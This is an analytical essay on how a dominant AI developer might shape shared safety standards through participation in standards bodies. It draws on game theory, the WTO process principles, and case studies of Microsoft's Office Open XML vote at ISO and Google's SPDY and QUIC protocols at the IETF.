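# How the largest AI developer can come to set shared safety norms

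## How shared standards are made and how one participant gains weight

A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as cutting a screw thread, formatting a web page or running a safety test. It is usually a public document, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) divides standards into technical ones, which fix interfaces, formats or test procedures, and management ones, which fix how an organisation runs itself, such as how it handles risk. Work on both kinds is under way for AI. Before anyone can compare how dangerous two AI models are, someone has to decide what counts as a test, which events count as incidents, and which benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) to use.

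Many shared standards come from standards bodies, organisations whose participants agree on technical documents that others then follow. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). No member can command another, but one company or state can shape a shared rule without threats, by contributing more drafts, people, tools or data than anyone else. This is norm-setting by participation, and it may grow into dominance, a lasting position in which one participant's proposals usually become the shared text and others can rarely change it.

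Some shared practices never pass through a standards body. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, describe four routes to a standard. A government agency with sole authority may write one. Several agencies may write rival standards, of which one wins acceptance. Companies may compete in the market, as the makers of the Blu-ray disc did, and the winner becomes a de facto standard. Or the interested parties may negotiate a formal, or consensus, standard in a private organisation that everyone recognises as the proper place for it. Mueller and Yoo's example of a de facto standard in AI is CUDA, the software platform for computing on Nvidia's chips. No committee adopted it, yet for a time hardly anyone could train an advanced model without it.

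Formal standards are called voluntary, but a text that engineers agree on can become part of the law in many countries. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, describe how a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty obliges governments to base their regulations on international standards, while leaving them some latitude over which standard to use and how.

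### How the bodies decide

ISO's members are national bodies, one per country, with one vote each. Companies have no vote, but their engineers do most of the drafting, at their employers' expense. At the end of 2009, according to Büthe and Mattli, ISO had roughly 50,000 individual participants and more than 2,400 working groups. A project goes through five stages, from proposal to approval, and the group settles the scope early and the details late. ISO defines consensus as "the absence of sustained opposition", and committees have overruled objections that gave no technical reason. A draft passes the formal ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from national bodies active in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes that give no technical reason do not count.

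The IETF, which writes many of the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership. Anyone may join its mailing lists and its three meetings a year. Participants speak as individuals, even when an employer pays for them to attend, and nobody counts votes. The chair of a working group judges whether it has reached "rough consensus", meaning that the group has dealt with every serious objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. Under this rule, a chair can pass over a stubborn minority, but can also hold a text back because one person has found a flaw that a hundred supporters cannot answer. A steering group of senior engineers reviews the text before publication.

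The members of the W3C, where many of the standards for web pages originate, are companies, universities, non-profits and some public agencies. They pay fees and send staff to working groups, which look for consensus. Each member has one representative on the committee that reviews the finished text, so at that stage a firm with thirty engineers in the working groups has the same formal voice as a university with one.

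AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study how to test them. They work together more loosely, through an international network whose agreements are not binding. Each institute answers to its own government and can decline a method that the others adopt. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe the institutes as part of a wider network of overlapping AI bodies with no centre, and think this arrangement suits a technology that changes so quickly.

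A large delegation gets no extra formal votes under any of these procedures. Whatever weight it has, it gains before the final decision.

### Why moving first can be enough

The political scientist Stephen Krasner supplied the usual explanation in a 1991 paper on global communications and national power. As Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) retell his argument in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, states often agree that any common rule is better than none and then fight over which one. Krasner thought states mostly quarrel about this choice, and that many theorists of international cooperation missed it because they treated cheating as the main obstacle. In their account, states would gain from a common rule but fear that others will break it. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, describes the fight over which rule to adopt as a struggle over where the outcome falls on the Pareto frontier,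 the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

Game theorists call this situation the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the theatre or dancing. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) applies this game to technical standards. Each player receives C if both adopt the same standard, an extra D if it is the standard that player prefers, and B if they fail to agree. In this example, two AI developers are choosing a common safety test, and C is 2, D is 1 and B is 0. Developer 1 prefers test X and Developer 2 prefers test Y. Each cell of the table lists Developer 1's payoff first.

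| | Developer 2 adopts X | Developer 2 adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 adopts X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer 1 adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both cells in which the developers match are stable, because a developer who switches alone drops to 0. The total payoff is 5 in each, so neither is more efficient. If Developer 1 commits to X before Developer 2 chooses, Developer 2 will follow, because it receives 2 by choosing X and 0 by holding out for Y. Developer 1 then receives 3 without threatening anyone. If Developer 2 commits first instead, both choose Y, so the advantage of moving first is D.

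The follower does reasonably well too, which may be why committees so often welcome someone who brings a finished draft. If the two developers choose at the same moment without talking, then in the equilibrium where both randomise, each picks its own favourite test three times in five. They match 48 percent of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average, compared with the 2 it would get by accepting the other's test.

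The argument rests on two conditions, and heavy participation may not meet either. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* points out that Developer 2 has to believe the commitment is irrevocable, and a draft that its author would readily rewrite is not a commitment. Developer 2 also has to need a shared standard. If it could get a payoff of 2.5 by going its own way, perhaps because it has a large market to itself, it would refuse X no matter who had moved first.

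*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares committees, where participants negotiate before anyone commits to a standard, with markets, where one party commits unilaterally and succeeds if the others follow. According to Farrell and Simcoe's summary, the model predicts that committees reach agreement more often but that markets settle on a standard sooner.

Krasner listed three ways states can use power in such a game: deciding who may play, setting the rules (including who moves first), and changing the payoffs through threats or promises. A participant who arrives early and prepared can sometimes get the benefit of moving first without any of that power. The rules can also help weaker states. The International Telecommunication Union gives each state one vote, so developing countries had a say in the allocation of radio frequencies, and the technologically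 advanced states could not ignore them. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* cites a later book-length study of satellite communications by Kai-Uwe Schrogl, which found that egalitarian principles helped the weaker states but that reform would have failed if their material position had not also improved.

### The channels of influence

In a committee, the closest equivalent to moving first is supplying the first draft, which the group then amends instead of replacing. ISO's procedure makes such a draft hard to replace. Büthe and Mattli point out that a group cannot return to an earlier stage, or reopen the technical points it settled there, unless the members later reject the draft outright. The commitment therefore becomes harder to revoke with each stage and comes closer to meeting the condition of irrevocability.

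An editor then turns the discussion into text, choosing among wordings that the meeting would have accepted equally well. The chair decides what the group discusses and for how long. At the IETF, the chair also decides when the group has agreed. The secretariat handles the paperwork. Büthe and Mattli note that members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, staffed the great majority of chairs and secretariats at ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They also note that secretariats offer opportunities to set the agenda. These jobs are tiring and few people volunteer for them, so a company that fills one may also be helping the other participants.

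Attendance and comments have a slower effect. Büthe and Mattli sum up ISO with "You have to play to win." Comments call for answers, so a company with twenty specialists can raise more objections, and answer more of other people's, than a consumer group that sends one person twice a year. But many comments only correct typing errors, so a count of comments means little without a count of those that changed the text.

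Reference software is a working program that others adopt as the practical meaning of a standard or test. Every document leaves gaps, and engineers tend to fill them by running the program, so whoever wrote it has made decisions that no meeting discussed. In AI, this may be the code that runs a benchmark, including its choices about how to word a question, how many attempts to allow and how to mark a partly correct answer. A program can lose this influence, though. Mueller and Yoo cite a report from January 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA for some functions, which cast doubt on whether CUDA was still indispensable.

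Control of data or models that others need matters much more in setting AI safety standards than it did for screw threads. Nobody can try out a test for dangerous capabilities without a capable model. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, decides who gets access to its models, to which version and for how long. It also holds the records of how people misuse its products. This control does not guarantee that others will believe what the developer says, because, as Farrell and Simcoe observe, firms and users grow more sceptical of self-interested participants' claims about their favoured design when technical performance is hard to measure.

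A participant with seats in several standards bodies can take the same draft to each, starting with the friendliest. Farrell and Simcoe cite a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which the sponsor of a technology picks the most sympathetic body whose approval will still sway users. A company may also join several bodies for defensive reasons. Ember, a networking start-up, allegedly did so to keep new standards away from its core technology.

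None of these channels involves coercion, which works by penalizing refusal. Market power also differs from them because it needs no meeting. When Wal-Mart committed to one specification for radio-frequency tags, its suppliers had a commercial reason to follow. Capture is a state in which a body that should serve a wide public serves the interests of those it should constrain. Heavy participation in drafting can lead to capture, but so can money or the hope of a well-paid job. Participation, coercion and market power are hardest to tell apart when a developer supplies software or data. A developer that lends its model to a testing group is participating. If it hints that it will withdraw access over a test it dislikes, it is making a threat, and its market power makes the threat work if nobody else has a comparable model.

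### Timely information and a single voice

If contributions decide outcomes, it matters who can contribute in time. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed manufacturers in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, and received 1,385 responses. They asked firms that had changed a draft at ISO or the IEC what had made the difference. Firms rated involvement, especially early involvement, well above any other reason, with 79 percent of European firms and 73 percent of American ones calling it important or very important.

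European firms were better placed to get involved early. More than 11 percent of them typically heard of a new standard during preliminary planning, compared with fewer than 7 percent of American firms. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a firm can affect the technical content, 83 percent of European firms knew of the standard, compared with just under 70 percent of American firms. The first drafts also tended to be closer to what European firms already did.

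Büthe and Mattli trace the gap to how standard-setting is organised at home. A European country usually has one national standards organisation, built much like ISO, which passes news down to firms and gathers their views into one position. The United States has several hundred competing organisations that treat early news as a benefit for their paying members. A country that brings several positions to ISO also weakens its objections, since meeting one of them may not satisfy the country as a whole. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), they report the reverse for international accounting rules, where American institutions are better organised and American interests tend to prevail. Size alone cannot explain why the same two economies, with much the same resources, each win in one field and lose in the other.

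In the same survey, a firm's size had no effect on whether or how often it took part, once the analysis controlled for exports, switching costs, earlier committee work and other factors. This result covers only participation, not how well large firms do when they take part. The survey has other limits. Firms were explaining their own successes, and a firm with better engineers might both attend more and win more. The industries included chemicals, steel and medical devices, where products change slowly compared with AI. Still, the mechanism carries over to AI fairly easily. A single AI company knows its own plans before anyone else does and has one position by default, while the universities, charities and small countries it negotiates with have to find out what is happening and then agree among themselves.

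### Expertise or advantage

Heavy participation often has an innocent explanation, since the people who build a technology know where it fails. On this view, the heaviest contributor wins arguments because its arguments are better, and everyone gets a sounder standard than they would have written alone. The sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli took a similar view of ISO and the IEC in 1999. They described standard-setting as a search for the best technical solution, which experts who share a scientific outlook can recognise regardless of who proposes it. Kerry and colleagues make the related point that governments cannot assess the newest AI models without working closely and continuously with industry.

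On a more suspicious reading of the same facts, the most knowledgeable engineers work for the company with the most to gain, and among several workable solutions they will recommend the one that suits their employer. This can happen without any lying if the company simply knows its own costs better than it knows other people's. Mueller and Yoo, who favour standards as a way to govern AI, concede that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests at odds with the public good, and that those best able to speak for the public tend to lack the technical knowledge to write concrete rules.

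In Büthe and Mattli's survey, 93 percent of European firms thought standards should be developed first and foremost internationally, compared with 52 percent of American firms in the same industries. This gap is evidence against the view that committees simply find the best answer, because both groups should then be equally content to see standards move to the international level. Where there are several good answers, somebody gains from the choice. That does not show that the choice was bad, or that the firms that gained knew less than they claimed.

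The two readings predict different things, at least in principle. If a heavy contributor gains influence through expertise, its proposals should hold up when outsiders check them, fail when the reasons for them are weak, and sometimes hurt its own products. If the rules are being shaped to suit the contributor, its existing practice should enter the text even where a rival option was as good, and objections from participants with fewer staff should fail because they lack the time to argue them. Expertise is also limited in AI safety, where even the best-informed company can know little. Kerry and colleagues quote an international expert report that found developers themselves still understood little about how their general-purpose models operate.

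### A yardstick for fair process

In 2000, the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade agreed on six principles for international standards. The principles set out what a fair process requires, regardless of which participant gets its way.

Transparency means that a standards body publishes its work programme, drafts and results, and leaves time for written comments. Openness means that the relevant bodies of every WTO member can take part without discrimination at every stage. Impartiality and consensus, which count as one principle, mean that every member's bodies have a meaningful opportunity to contribute, that the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and that the standards body tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. Effectiveness and relevance mean that a standard should meet real regulatory and market needs without distorting competition. Coherence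 means that standards bodies should avoid duplicating each other's work. The development dimension means that they should look for practical ways to help poorer countries take part.

A dispute over skis shows why openness matters in setting standards. Büthe and Mattli recount that in 1986 a Japanese product-safety association adopted a ski standard at the request of the country's young ski industry. The standard was ostensibly needed because Japanese snow was different, but no foreign manufacturer's skis met it, and the committee had kept foreign makers out of its meetings. The standard was dropped after the American and European governments began a trade dispute, but by then the season's sales were more or less over.

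The principles are harder to apply to a participant who breaks no rule. A body can publish every draft, admit every country and answer every comment while one company writes most of the text, because others may not be able to afford to travel to the meetings. The requirements to offer meaningful opportunities to contribute and to avoid favouring particular suppliers come closest to addressing this problem, but they are also the hardest to measure. The principles were written for international standards used in trade, so they may not cover a club of companies or a network of government institutes, though they remain a useful comparison. The WTO committee has itself considered whether the six principles are still relevant, in an October 2020 session listed on the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* page.

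### Which developer is the largest

In late 2026, no single company is the largest AI developer by every reasonable measure. Model rankings depend on the benchmark and can change with the next release. User counts favour a firm that adds AI to a search engine or phone that people already have. The company with the most computing power may rent much of it to a rival laboratory. Total revenue overstates the AI business of a conglomerate with large advertising or retail operations, unless its AI revenue can be separated out.

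The choice of measure matters because each kind of size gives a developer a different kind of influence. Outside testers most want access to the best model. A developer with many users has many records of misuse, which give it a strong influence when a group decides what counts as an incident. Computing power lets a developer run large tests that others cannot repeat. Revenue pays for staff and travel, and lets a developer keep participating for years. But any of these companies may decide that standards meetings are a waste of time, and a much smaller firm can then be the largest contributor.

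The developer may also be a state. Kerry and colleagues, writing in February 2025, cite an estimate that puts total AI investment at $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. The United States was clearly the largest by that measure, although they expected the distribution to shift if developers such as DeepSeek went on building successfully on open models. But a government does not control what companies in its country invest. Those companies may want different standards, and Büthe and Mattli's evidence on American manufacturers shows that national wealth helps little when nobody has reconciled the companies' positions.

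Four questions separate influence from activity, whether the contributor is a firm or a state. The first is what the participant supplied compared with others. Forty drafts are a lot if the next contributor brought three, but not if five others brought forty each. The second is what changed in the text or the decision. The answer needs a specific clause, definition or vote, since attendance alone does not show influence. The third is whether the result would have been the same without the participant. The expertise reading matters here, because a rule that any competent group would have written shows little influence by its drafter. The fourth is what limited the participant, such as a voting rule, a rival with its own software, a government able to walk away, or a chair who insisted on hearing the lone dissenter.

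## Microsoft and the Office Open XML vote at ISO, 2006 to 2008

In December 2006 the trade association Ecma International sent ISO a file format called Office Open XML. Microsoft had written it for the word-processing documents, spreadsheets and presentations made in its Office programs. ISO had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, seven months earlier. Microsoft tried to win approval for its own format partly by supplying the text and partly by influencing who would vote on it.

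For years Microsoft had kept its Office formats secret. Nearly everyone used Office, so rivals had to imitate its formats, and their imperfect copies gave customers another reason to stay with Office. *Gouverner la standardisation par les changements d'arène* (Diaz, Dudouet and colleagues, 2009) traces how this began to change. In 2002 Sun Microsystems offered the format of its OpenOffice programs to OASIS, an industry consortium. In 2004 the European Union asked OASIS to consider submitting that format to ISO, and asked Microsoft to submit its own to an international standards body. OASIS adopted Sun's format as OpenDocument in 2005, and ISO approved it in May 2006 with no votes against.

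ISO standards usually become national ones, and public administrations buy a great deal of office software. Diaz and colleagues argue that if OpenDocument had remained the only ISO standard, Microsoft would have had to build it into Office and become a follower of Sun. The analyst Rob Helm made a similar point about sales in *Office XML Loses Initial ISO Vote* (Helm, 2007), writing that approval of Microsoft's format would put the two formats on an equal footing and help Microsoft answer its critics in the public sector. Microsoft argued that customers should have a choice. According to ISO (2008), the submitters also wanted to preserve two decades of documents made with ageing programs, and no outsider knew those documents as well as Microsoft did.

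### The fast track

ISO and the IEC handle information technology in a joint committee, JTC 1, which then had its own rules. Its fast-track procedure let certain outside organisations submit a finished standard for ballot, skipping the early committee stages. One of these organisations was Ecma, and Microsoft had taken its format to Ecma in November 2005.

Two Microsoft employees chaired Ecma's drafting committee, whose task was to produce a standard fully compatible with Microsoft's format. The other members included Apple, Intel, Novell, the British Library and the US Library of Congress. The text grew from 2,000 pages to more than 6,000 in about a year. Ecma approved it by 20 votes to 1, with IBM voting against. IBM earned more from services than from packaged software and had announced that its own office programs would use OpenDocument.

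According to a memo by the heads of ISO and the IEC, reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), national bodies had 30 days in January 2007 to report any contradiction with existing standards, and 20 replied. The officials in charge could have called a meeting about these objections, but they decided that only the national bodies could settle them and opened a five-month ballot in April. National committees had about seven times as much to read as they had for OpenDocument, which ran to 867 pages.

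Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007) includes ISO's announcement that the draft missed both usual thresholds for approval. The draft received one more negative vote than the limit allowed. Participating members are the national bodies active in JTC 1, and the table leaves out abstentions.

| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes among participating members | at least 66.66% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% (24 of 32) |
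| No votes among all national bodies | at most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% (10 of 71) |

The first ballot also brought 3,500 comments. Without the duplicates, just over 1,000 remained, and Ecma answered them in 1,027 responses that filled 1,600 pages. Delegates had five days in Geneva, from 25 to 29 February 2008, to go through the responses. By South Africa's count, they discussed 67. They decided the rest by a vote without discussion, a method they had approved by 29 votes to none, with 2 abstentions.

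Alex Brown, who ran the meeting, defended the bulk vote in *ISO officials, others dispute Open XML meeting was flawed* (Lai, 2008). A Microsoft engineer argued in the company's *More thoughts on last week's BRM* that countries had little reason to reject Ecma's changes unless they preferred the unamended draft. Many countries had reviewed only the points they cared about and abstained on the others. South Africa's national body objected that the vote amounted to a blank cheque for the draft's authors. Both descriptions seem fair, since the changes probably improved the text but hardly anyone had checked most of them.

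National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes. They had no revised text to read, because the rules did not require one at that stage. Seven participating members moved from no to yes: Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Japan, Korea and Norway. Three more moved from abstention to yes, and the draft passed.

ISO attributed the reversal to the revisions, but Diaz and colleagues also describe intense lobbying. France changed its vote from no to abstention. One committee member told an interviewer that two government directorates had favoured a no vote on 25 March and changed their position three days later. The previous October, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had visited the French prime minister less than ten days before officials shelved a draft rule recommending OpenDocument to the administration. Diaz and colleagues concede that they have only circumstantial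 evidence of a link between the visit and the decision.

### New members, in Sweden and at ISO

The Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) let companies vote in its committee on the format for a fee of roughly €2,000. In the two weeks before the Swedish vote in August 2007, the number of voting members grew from 9 to 34, according to members quoted in *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007). Some joined as late as the day before, BetaNews reported in *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007), and The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) reports that the late joiners had taken no part in the earlier discussions. The result was 25 in favour, 6 against and 3 abstentions. McNevin reports that the votes against and the abstentions came from the original nine members, so by that account all 25 votes in favour came from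 new members.

McNevin counted 23 new companies, all certified Microsoft partners. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) makes a weaker claim, that many of the newcomers had strong links to Microsoft. A leaked memo, which caused more trouble than the number of new companies did, promised partners that Microsoft would help with their marketing and make other resources available if they joined, according to *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures*, by the digital-rights group EDRi.

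Jason Matusow, who directed Microsoft's standards work, gave the company's side in a blog post, Microsoft's *Open XML*. He said that one employee had written to two partners against company policy and had told them within hours to disregard the message. Microsoft informed SIS when the company's Swedish managers found out. Matusow agreed that Microsoft had encouraged partners to join, but pointed out that the rules allowed it, that partners paid their own fees, and that IBM had phoned many of the same firms asking them to vote no. Google had also joined late. Diaz and colleagues doubt that an employee would have made such an offer alone, but have no firm evidence that managers were involved.

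SIS annulled the vote because one company had voted twice, as Linux Pro Magazine reported in *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*, not because of the newcomers or the memo. Sweden had no time to vote again before ISO's deadline, so it abstained. The abstention still helped Microsoft if the original committee would otherwise have voted no. SIS later changed its rules to require members to take part in the work before voting.

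Packing a national committee did not always decide the country's vote. Norway's committee grew from six or seven members to 30, and most of them still opposed the format, but the administrators of the national standards body changed Norway's vote to yes.

Membership also grew at ISO, where eleven national bodies upgraded from observer to participating member in the months, and often the days, before the September ballot closed. Nine voted yes, one abstained and Ecuador voted no. The lawyer Andy Updegrove, whose firm represented OASIS, found in *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due* that eight of the eleven did not vote in a later ballot of the subcommittee on document formats. The XML specialist Rick Jelliffe replied that many earlier recruits were no better, and listed eleven that had no record of voting on other drafts. They had split evenly on Office Open XML, with five for, five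 against and one abstention. He thought both formats had attracted members who cared about nothing else.

The subcommittee's work on other standards suffered. Under the rules, a ballot in the subcommittee failed if more than half of the participating members did not vote. *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34, 2007) records that a ballot that closed on 3 September 2007, the day after the Office Open XML ballot, failed for this reason. In *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1/SC34/WG1* (Bryan, 2007), Martin Bryan, the outgoing head of one of the subcommittee's working groups, complained of a trend he called "standardization by corporation". He wrote that about two-thirds of the new members were ignoring their duty to vote, and that his group had to ballot finished standards again.

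### The appeals and the inquiry

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. They objected that officials had not dealt properly with the contradictions, that the Geneva meeting was too short, and that nobody had released a final text. South Africa also complained that large multinationals could influence many national bodies at once, and that the resulting block votes overrode legitimate objections.

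In their memo, the heads of ISO and the IEC recommended taking the complaints no further. They admitted some of the facts, including the missing text, but judged them irrelevant because the rules had not required anything else. They said it was up to the national bodies to judge whether they had enough time to read the draft and whether big companies had dominated the process, and that these bodies had already done so by voting. This answer is weak against complaints about how the votes came about, but it follows from ISO's structure, which lets each country decide how it arrives at its vote.

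An appeal needed the support of two-thirds of ISO's and the IEC's management boards to proceed, according to the announcement reproduced in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). None of the appeals got it. Updegrove published the IEC board's votes in *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals*. The question appeared on the ballot paper twice, in opposite forms, and some members gave inconsistent answers. By Updegrove's reading, support for hearing an appeal ranged from 2 of the 12 members who took a side on India's to 5 of 14 on South Africa's. He doubted that the confusion changed the outcome.

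In January 2008, the European Commission opened two antitrust cases against Microsoft. According to DW, one would examine whether Office Open XML worked well enough with competitors' products. The Commission stressed that it was investigating complaints and had no evidence of wrongdoing. In February it extended the Office Open XML case to Microsoft's possible influence on the ISO vote, as EDRi's *Microsoft's actions investigated again by the European Commission* describes. It also wrote to national bodies to ask how they had prepared their votes.

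### What changed afterwards

ISO's first reforms mostly endorsed what had happened. In November 2008 JTC 1 resolved that having more than one standard for the same job could sometimes serve the market best. Its working group on procedure recommended running future resolution meetings much as the Geneva one had been run, as a single meeting open to every national body, with the editor's proposed answers available beforehand. None of these recommendations stopped a country from upgrading its membership just before a vote, or a company from recruiting its partners to a national committee.

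Sweden opposed hearing the appeals, but it had asked for a review of the fast-track rules and for JTC 1's rulebook to move closer to the one other committees used. JTC 1 has since given up its separate rulebook, and by 2023 it worked under a supplement to the common directives (ISO/IEC 2023, consolidated edition).

After approval, ISO's subcommittee on document formats also took over maintenance of the standard, and with it control of the text, although Ecma had proposed to keep that job. Microsoft remained the largest presence in the new maintenance group, with 5 of the 16 people at a June 2009 meeting, but Murata Makoto, a Japanese specialist, led the group.

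Microsoft was slow to support the standard it had fought for. In May 2008 it announced that Office 2007 would support OpenDocument, but that support for ISO's version of Office Open XML would come only in the next major release, in 2010. The format spread as .docx, the file type Office saves by default, but probably because people used Office. ISO's approval mattered more to public buyers. After the vote, French officials revived their shelved rule and said they had taken the new standard into account. OpenDocument also survived, and NATO made it mandatory. Diaz and colleagues call the result a Pyrrhic victory because Microsoft kept its market but could no longer keep its formats secret.

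### Participation or packing

Microsoft supplied far more of this text than anyone else, largely because nobody else could have described the old Office formats so fully. It wrote the original draft, and its employees chaired the committee that revised it. Probably no one else would have proposed a second ISO standard for office documents, so the decision to have two was due in large part to Microsoft.

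Expertise does not explain why 25 new voters joined in Sweden. A reseller of Microsoft products has a real interest in such a vote, and the rules allowed it to join. But participation starts to become vote-packing when new members contribute only their votes, as most of the Swedish newcomers seem to have done. The offer of marketing support went further, whoever authorised it, because it rewarded companies for joining and voting for Office Open XML.

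It is less clear that packing decided the result. The draft failed in September 2007 with 53 percent support among participating members, and would have had 36 percent without the eleven late upgrades. In March 2008 it passed with 75 percent, and would still have passed without them, with 73 percent. Diaz and colleagues found that 53 of the 87 national bodies in the Office Open XML vote had not voted on OpenDocument. Leaving out all 53 brings the final share of no votes to exactly 25 percent, the most that the rules allowed. These calculations assume that every other vote would have stayed the same, but a heavier defeat in September might have discouraged the countries that later changed sides. They also leave out any packing inside national committees.

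Microsoft's influence still had limits. It lost the first ballot despite the late membership upgrades, IBM recruited voters against it, and it needed established members such as Japan and Britain to change their minds. Those countries may have responded to the revised text, to lobbying or to both. Of the ways to gain influence at a standards body, recruiting voters has the least to do with contributing knowledge. Judging by the published figures, it may have added little to the influence Microsoft gained by writing the draft.

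## Google, HTTP/2 and QUIC at the IETF

At the IETF, a company has to persuade the engineers in a working group to adopt its design, whereas at ISO Microsoft sought national votes. Google has persuaded IETF working groups to adopt two of its web protocols. It wrote each protocol, ran it between its own browser and servers, and then offered the text to the IETF as a first draft. SPDY became HTTP/2 in 2015, and QUIC became a standard in 2021.

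HTTP is the set of rules by which browsers request pages and servers send them. A modern page consists of dozens of files, which older browsers fetched by opening several connections at once. Nottingham's *Catching up with… Internet Protocol Evolution* explains that this caused congestion and let some traffic crowd out the rest. HTTP/2 mixes pieces of many files on one connection. That connection still runs over TCP, an older protocol that delivers data in order and resends whatever gets lost. If one packet goes missing, TCP holds back everything sent after it, including pieces of other files that have arrived intact.

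QUIC replaces TCP and removes this delay, so a lost packet holds up only the file it belongs to. It runs over UDP, a much simpler protocol that does little more than send packets. *QUIC* (Hamilton, Iyengar et al., 2016) describes the new protocol as matching the reliability of TCP and the security of TLS, the encryption that protects most websites.

### SPDY as the starting text

The online guide *http2 explained* notes that Google developed SPDY in the open and invited everyone to take part, but obviously benefited from running a popular browser and a large number of busy servers. Most engineers with an idea for a faster web control one end of a connection at best, whereas Google could change both ends, measure how quickly pages loaded and try again. By November 2012, Firefox, Opera and Amazon's Silk browser had joined Chrome in supporting SPDY (InfoQ, 2012).

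That year the IETF's HTTP working group asked for proposals for the first new version of HTTP since 1999. Slides from an IETF meeting list three: SPDY, HTTP Speed+Mobility and Network-Friendly Upgrade. HTTP Speed+Mobility, by Rob Trace and others at Microsoft, used SPDY as one of its two foundations. Microsoft was a rival of Google with its own browser, but it was amending Google's design instead of replacing it.

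The group's charter then named SPDY as the starting point. Belshe, Peon and colleagues (2012) posted the first draft of HTTP/2 under the title *SPDY Protocol*. It was a direct copy of Google's text, with a note that it did not yet reflect consensus. Its authors worked for Google, Microsoft, the software firm Isode and a start-up called Twist. Mike Belshe, who worked for Twist, had helped create SPDY while at Google.

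The group then made many changes to SPDY. SPDY had used an ordinary method to compress the headers, the lines of information sent with each request. In 2012 two security researchers showed that an attacker could work out secret cookies by watching how well such requests compressed. The group adopted HPACK, a safer method written by one engineer from Google and another from Canon. Microsoft's *Start Prototyping With the First Implementable Draft of HTTP/2.0* encouraged developers to try a version built from the features that had won rough consensus by then. Google later agreed to drop SPDY in favour of the group's protocol, as CIO's *Google Chrome embraces the faster, more secure next-gen HTTP 2.0 standard* describes.

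The working group could not agree to require encryption, which SPDY had used in practice, so the HTTP/2 standard left it optional. Chrome and Firefox then supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, which made encryption all but mandatory on the public web.

Google's contribution to HTTP/2 probably mattered most for timing. Other engineers also wanted to send many files over one connection, and the IETF working group might well have reached a similar design without Google's SPDY protocol. But the group would have started later, and from a text that nobody had tried on millions of users.

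### QUIC in use before the standard

From 2014 Google ran QUIC between its services and Chrome, and later its phone apps. *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley, Riddoch et al., 2017) reported that QUIC cut delays in Google Search by 3.6 to 8 percent, and the share of time YouTube viewers spent waiting for stalled videos by 15 to 18 percent. The paper estimated that QUIC already carried 7 percent of internet traffic.

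No university and hardly any company could have run that experiment. It also reversed the usual order of work. *Taking a Long Look at QUIC* (Molavi Kakhki, Jero and colleagues, 2017) points out that engineers normally publish repeatable tests of a new transport protocol before anyone deploys it at scale, including tests of whether it shares a busy link fairly with older protocols. In the paper's own tests, QUIC generally outperformed TCP, but its advantage shrank on mobile devices and it handled packets arriving out of order badly. These outside tests therefore supported Google's main claim, with exceptions that Google's averages had not made obvious.

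Google did not need a standard to use QUIC between its own products. In *Long time to standard*, a November 2020 thread on an IETF mailing list, Google's Warren Kumari wrote that standardising a protocol takes months or years and involves travel and long email discussions. Google made an exception for QUIC because it expected the IETF's involvement to spread the protocol more widely. In *Collaboration in the IETF*, Welzl, Oepen and colleagues call Google's approach "shoot first, discuss later" and ask whether big companies now use the IETF to approve protocols that are already established.

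### What the working group changed

According to *QUIC story* (Malis, 2022), the IETF held its first meeting on QUIC in July 2016, and a working group met that November. The group's charter called for an encrypted protocol that ran over UDP and carried many streams of data at once. Google had already built such a protocol, so the charter settled the main outline before the group began on the details. But Google shared control of the group. Neither of the first chairs, Lars Eggert and Mark Nottingham, worked for Google, and the draft that replaced Google's text (Iyengar and Thomson, 2017) had one editor from Google and one from Mozilla.

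The group kept the outline but rewrote most of the text. In late 2017, Nottingham counted more than ten partial implementations. With that many programs to test against each other, developers could no longer settle the meaning of an unclear sentence just by checking Google's code.

| | Google's QUIC | IETF standard |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying protocol | UDP | UDP |
| Several streams on one connection | Yes | Yes |
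| Setting up encryption | Google's own method | TLS 1.3 |
| Relation to HTTP | Built around HTTP/2 | General transport, with HTTP/3 as a separate standard |
| Packet numbers | Visible to networks | Hidden |
| Aid for measuring delay | None | One optional bit |

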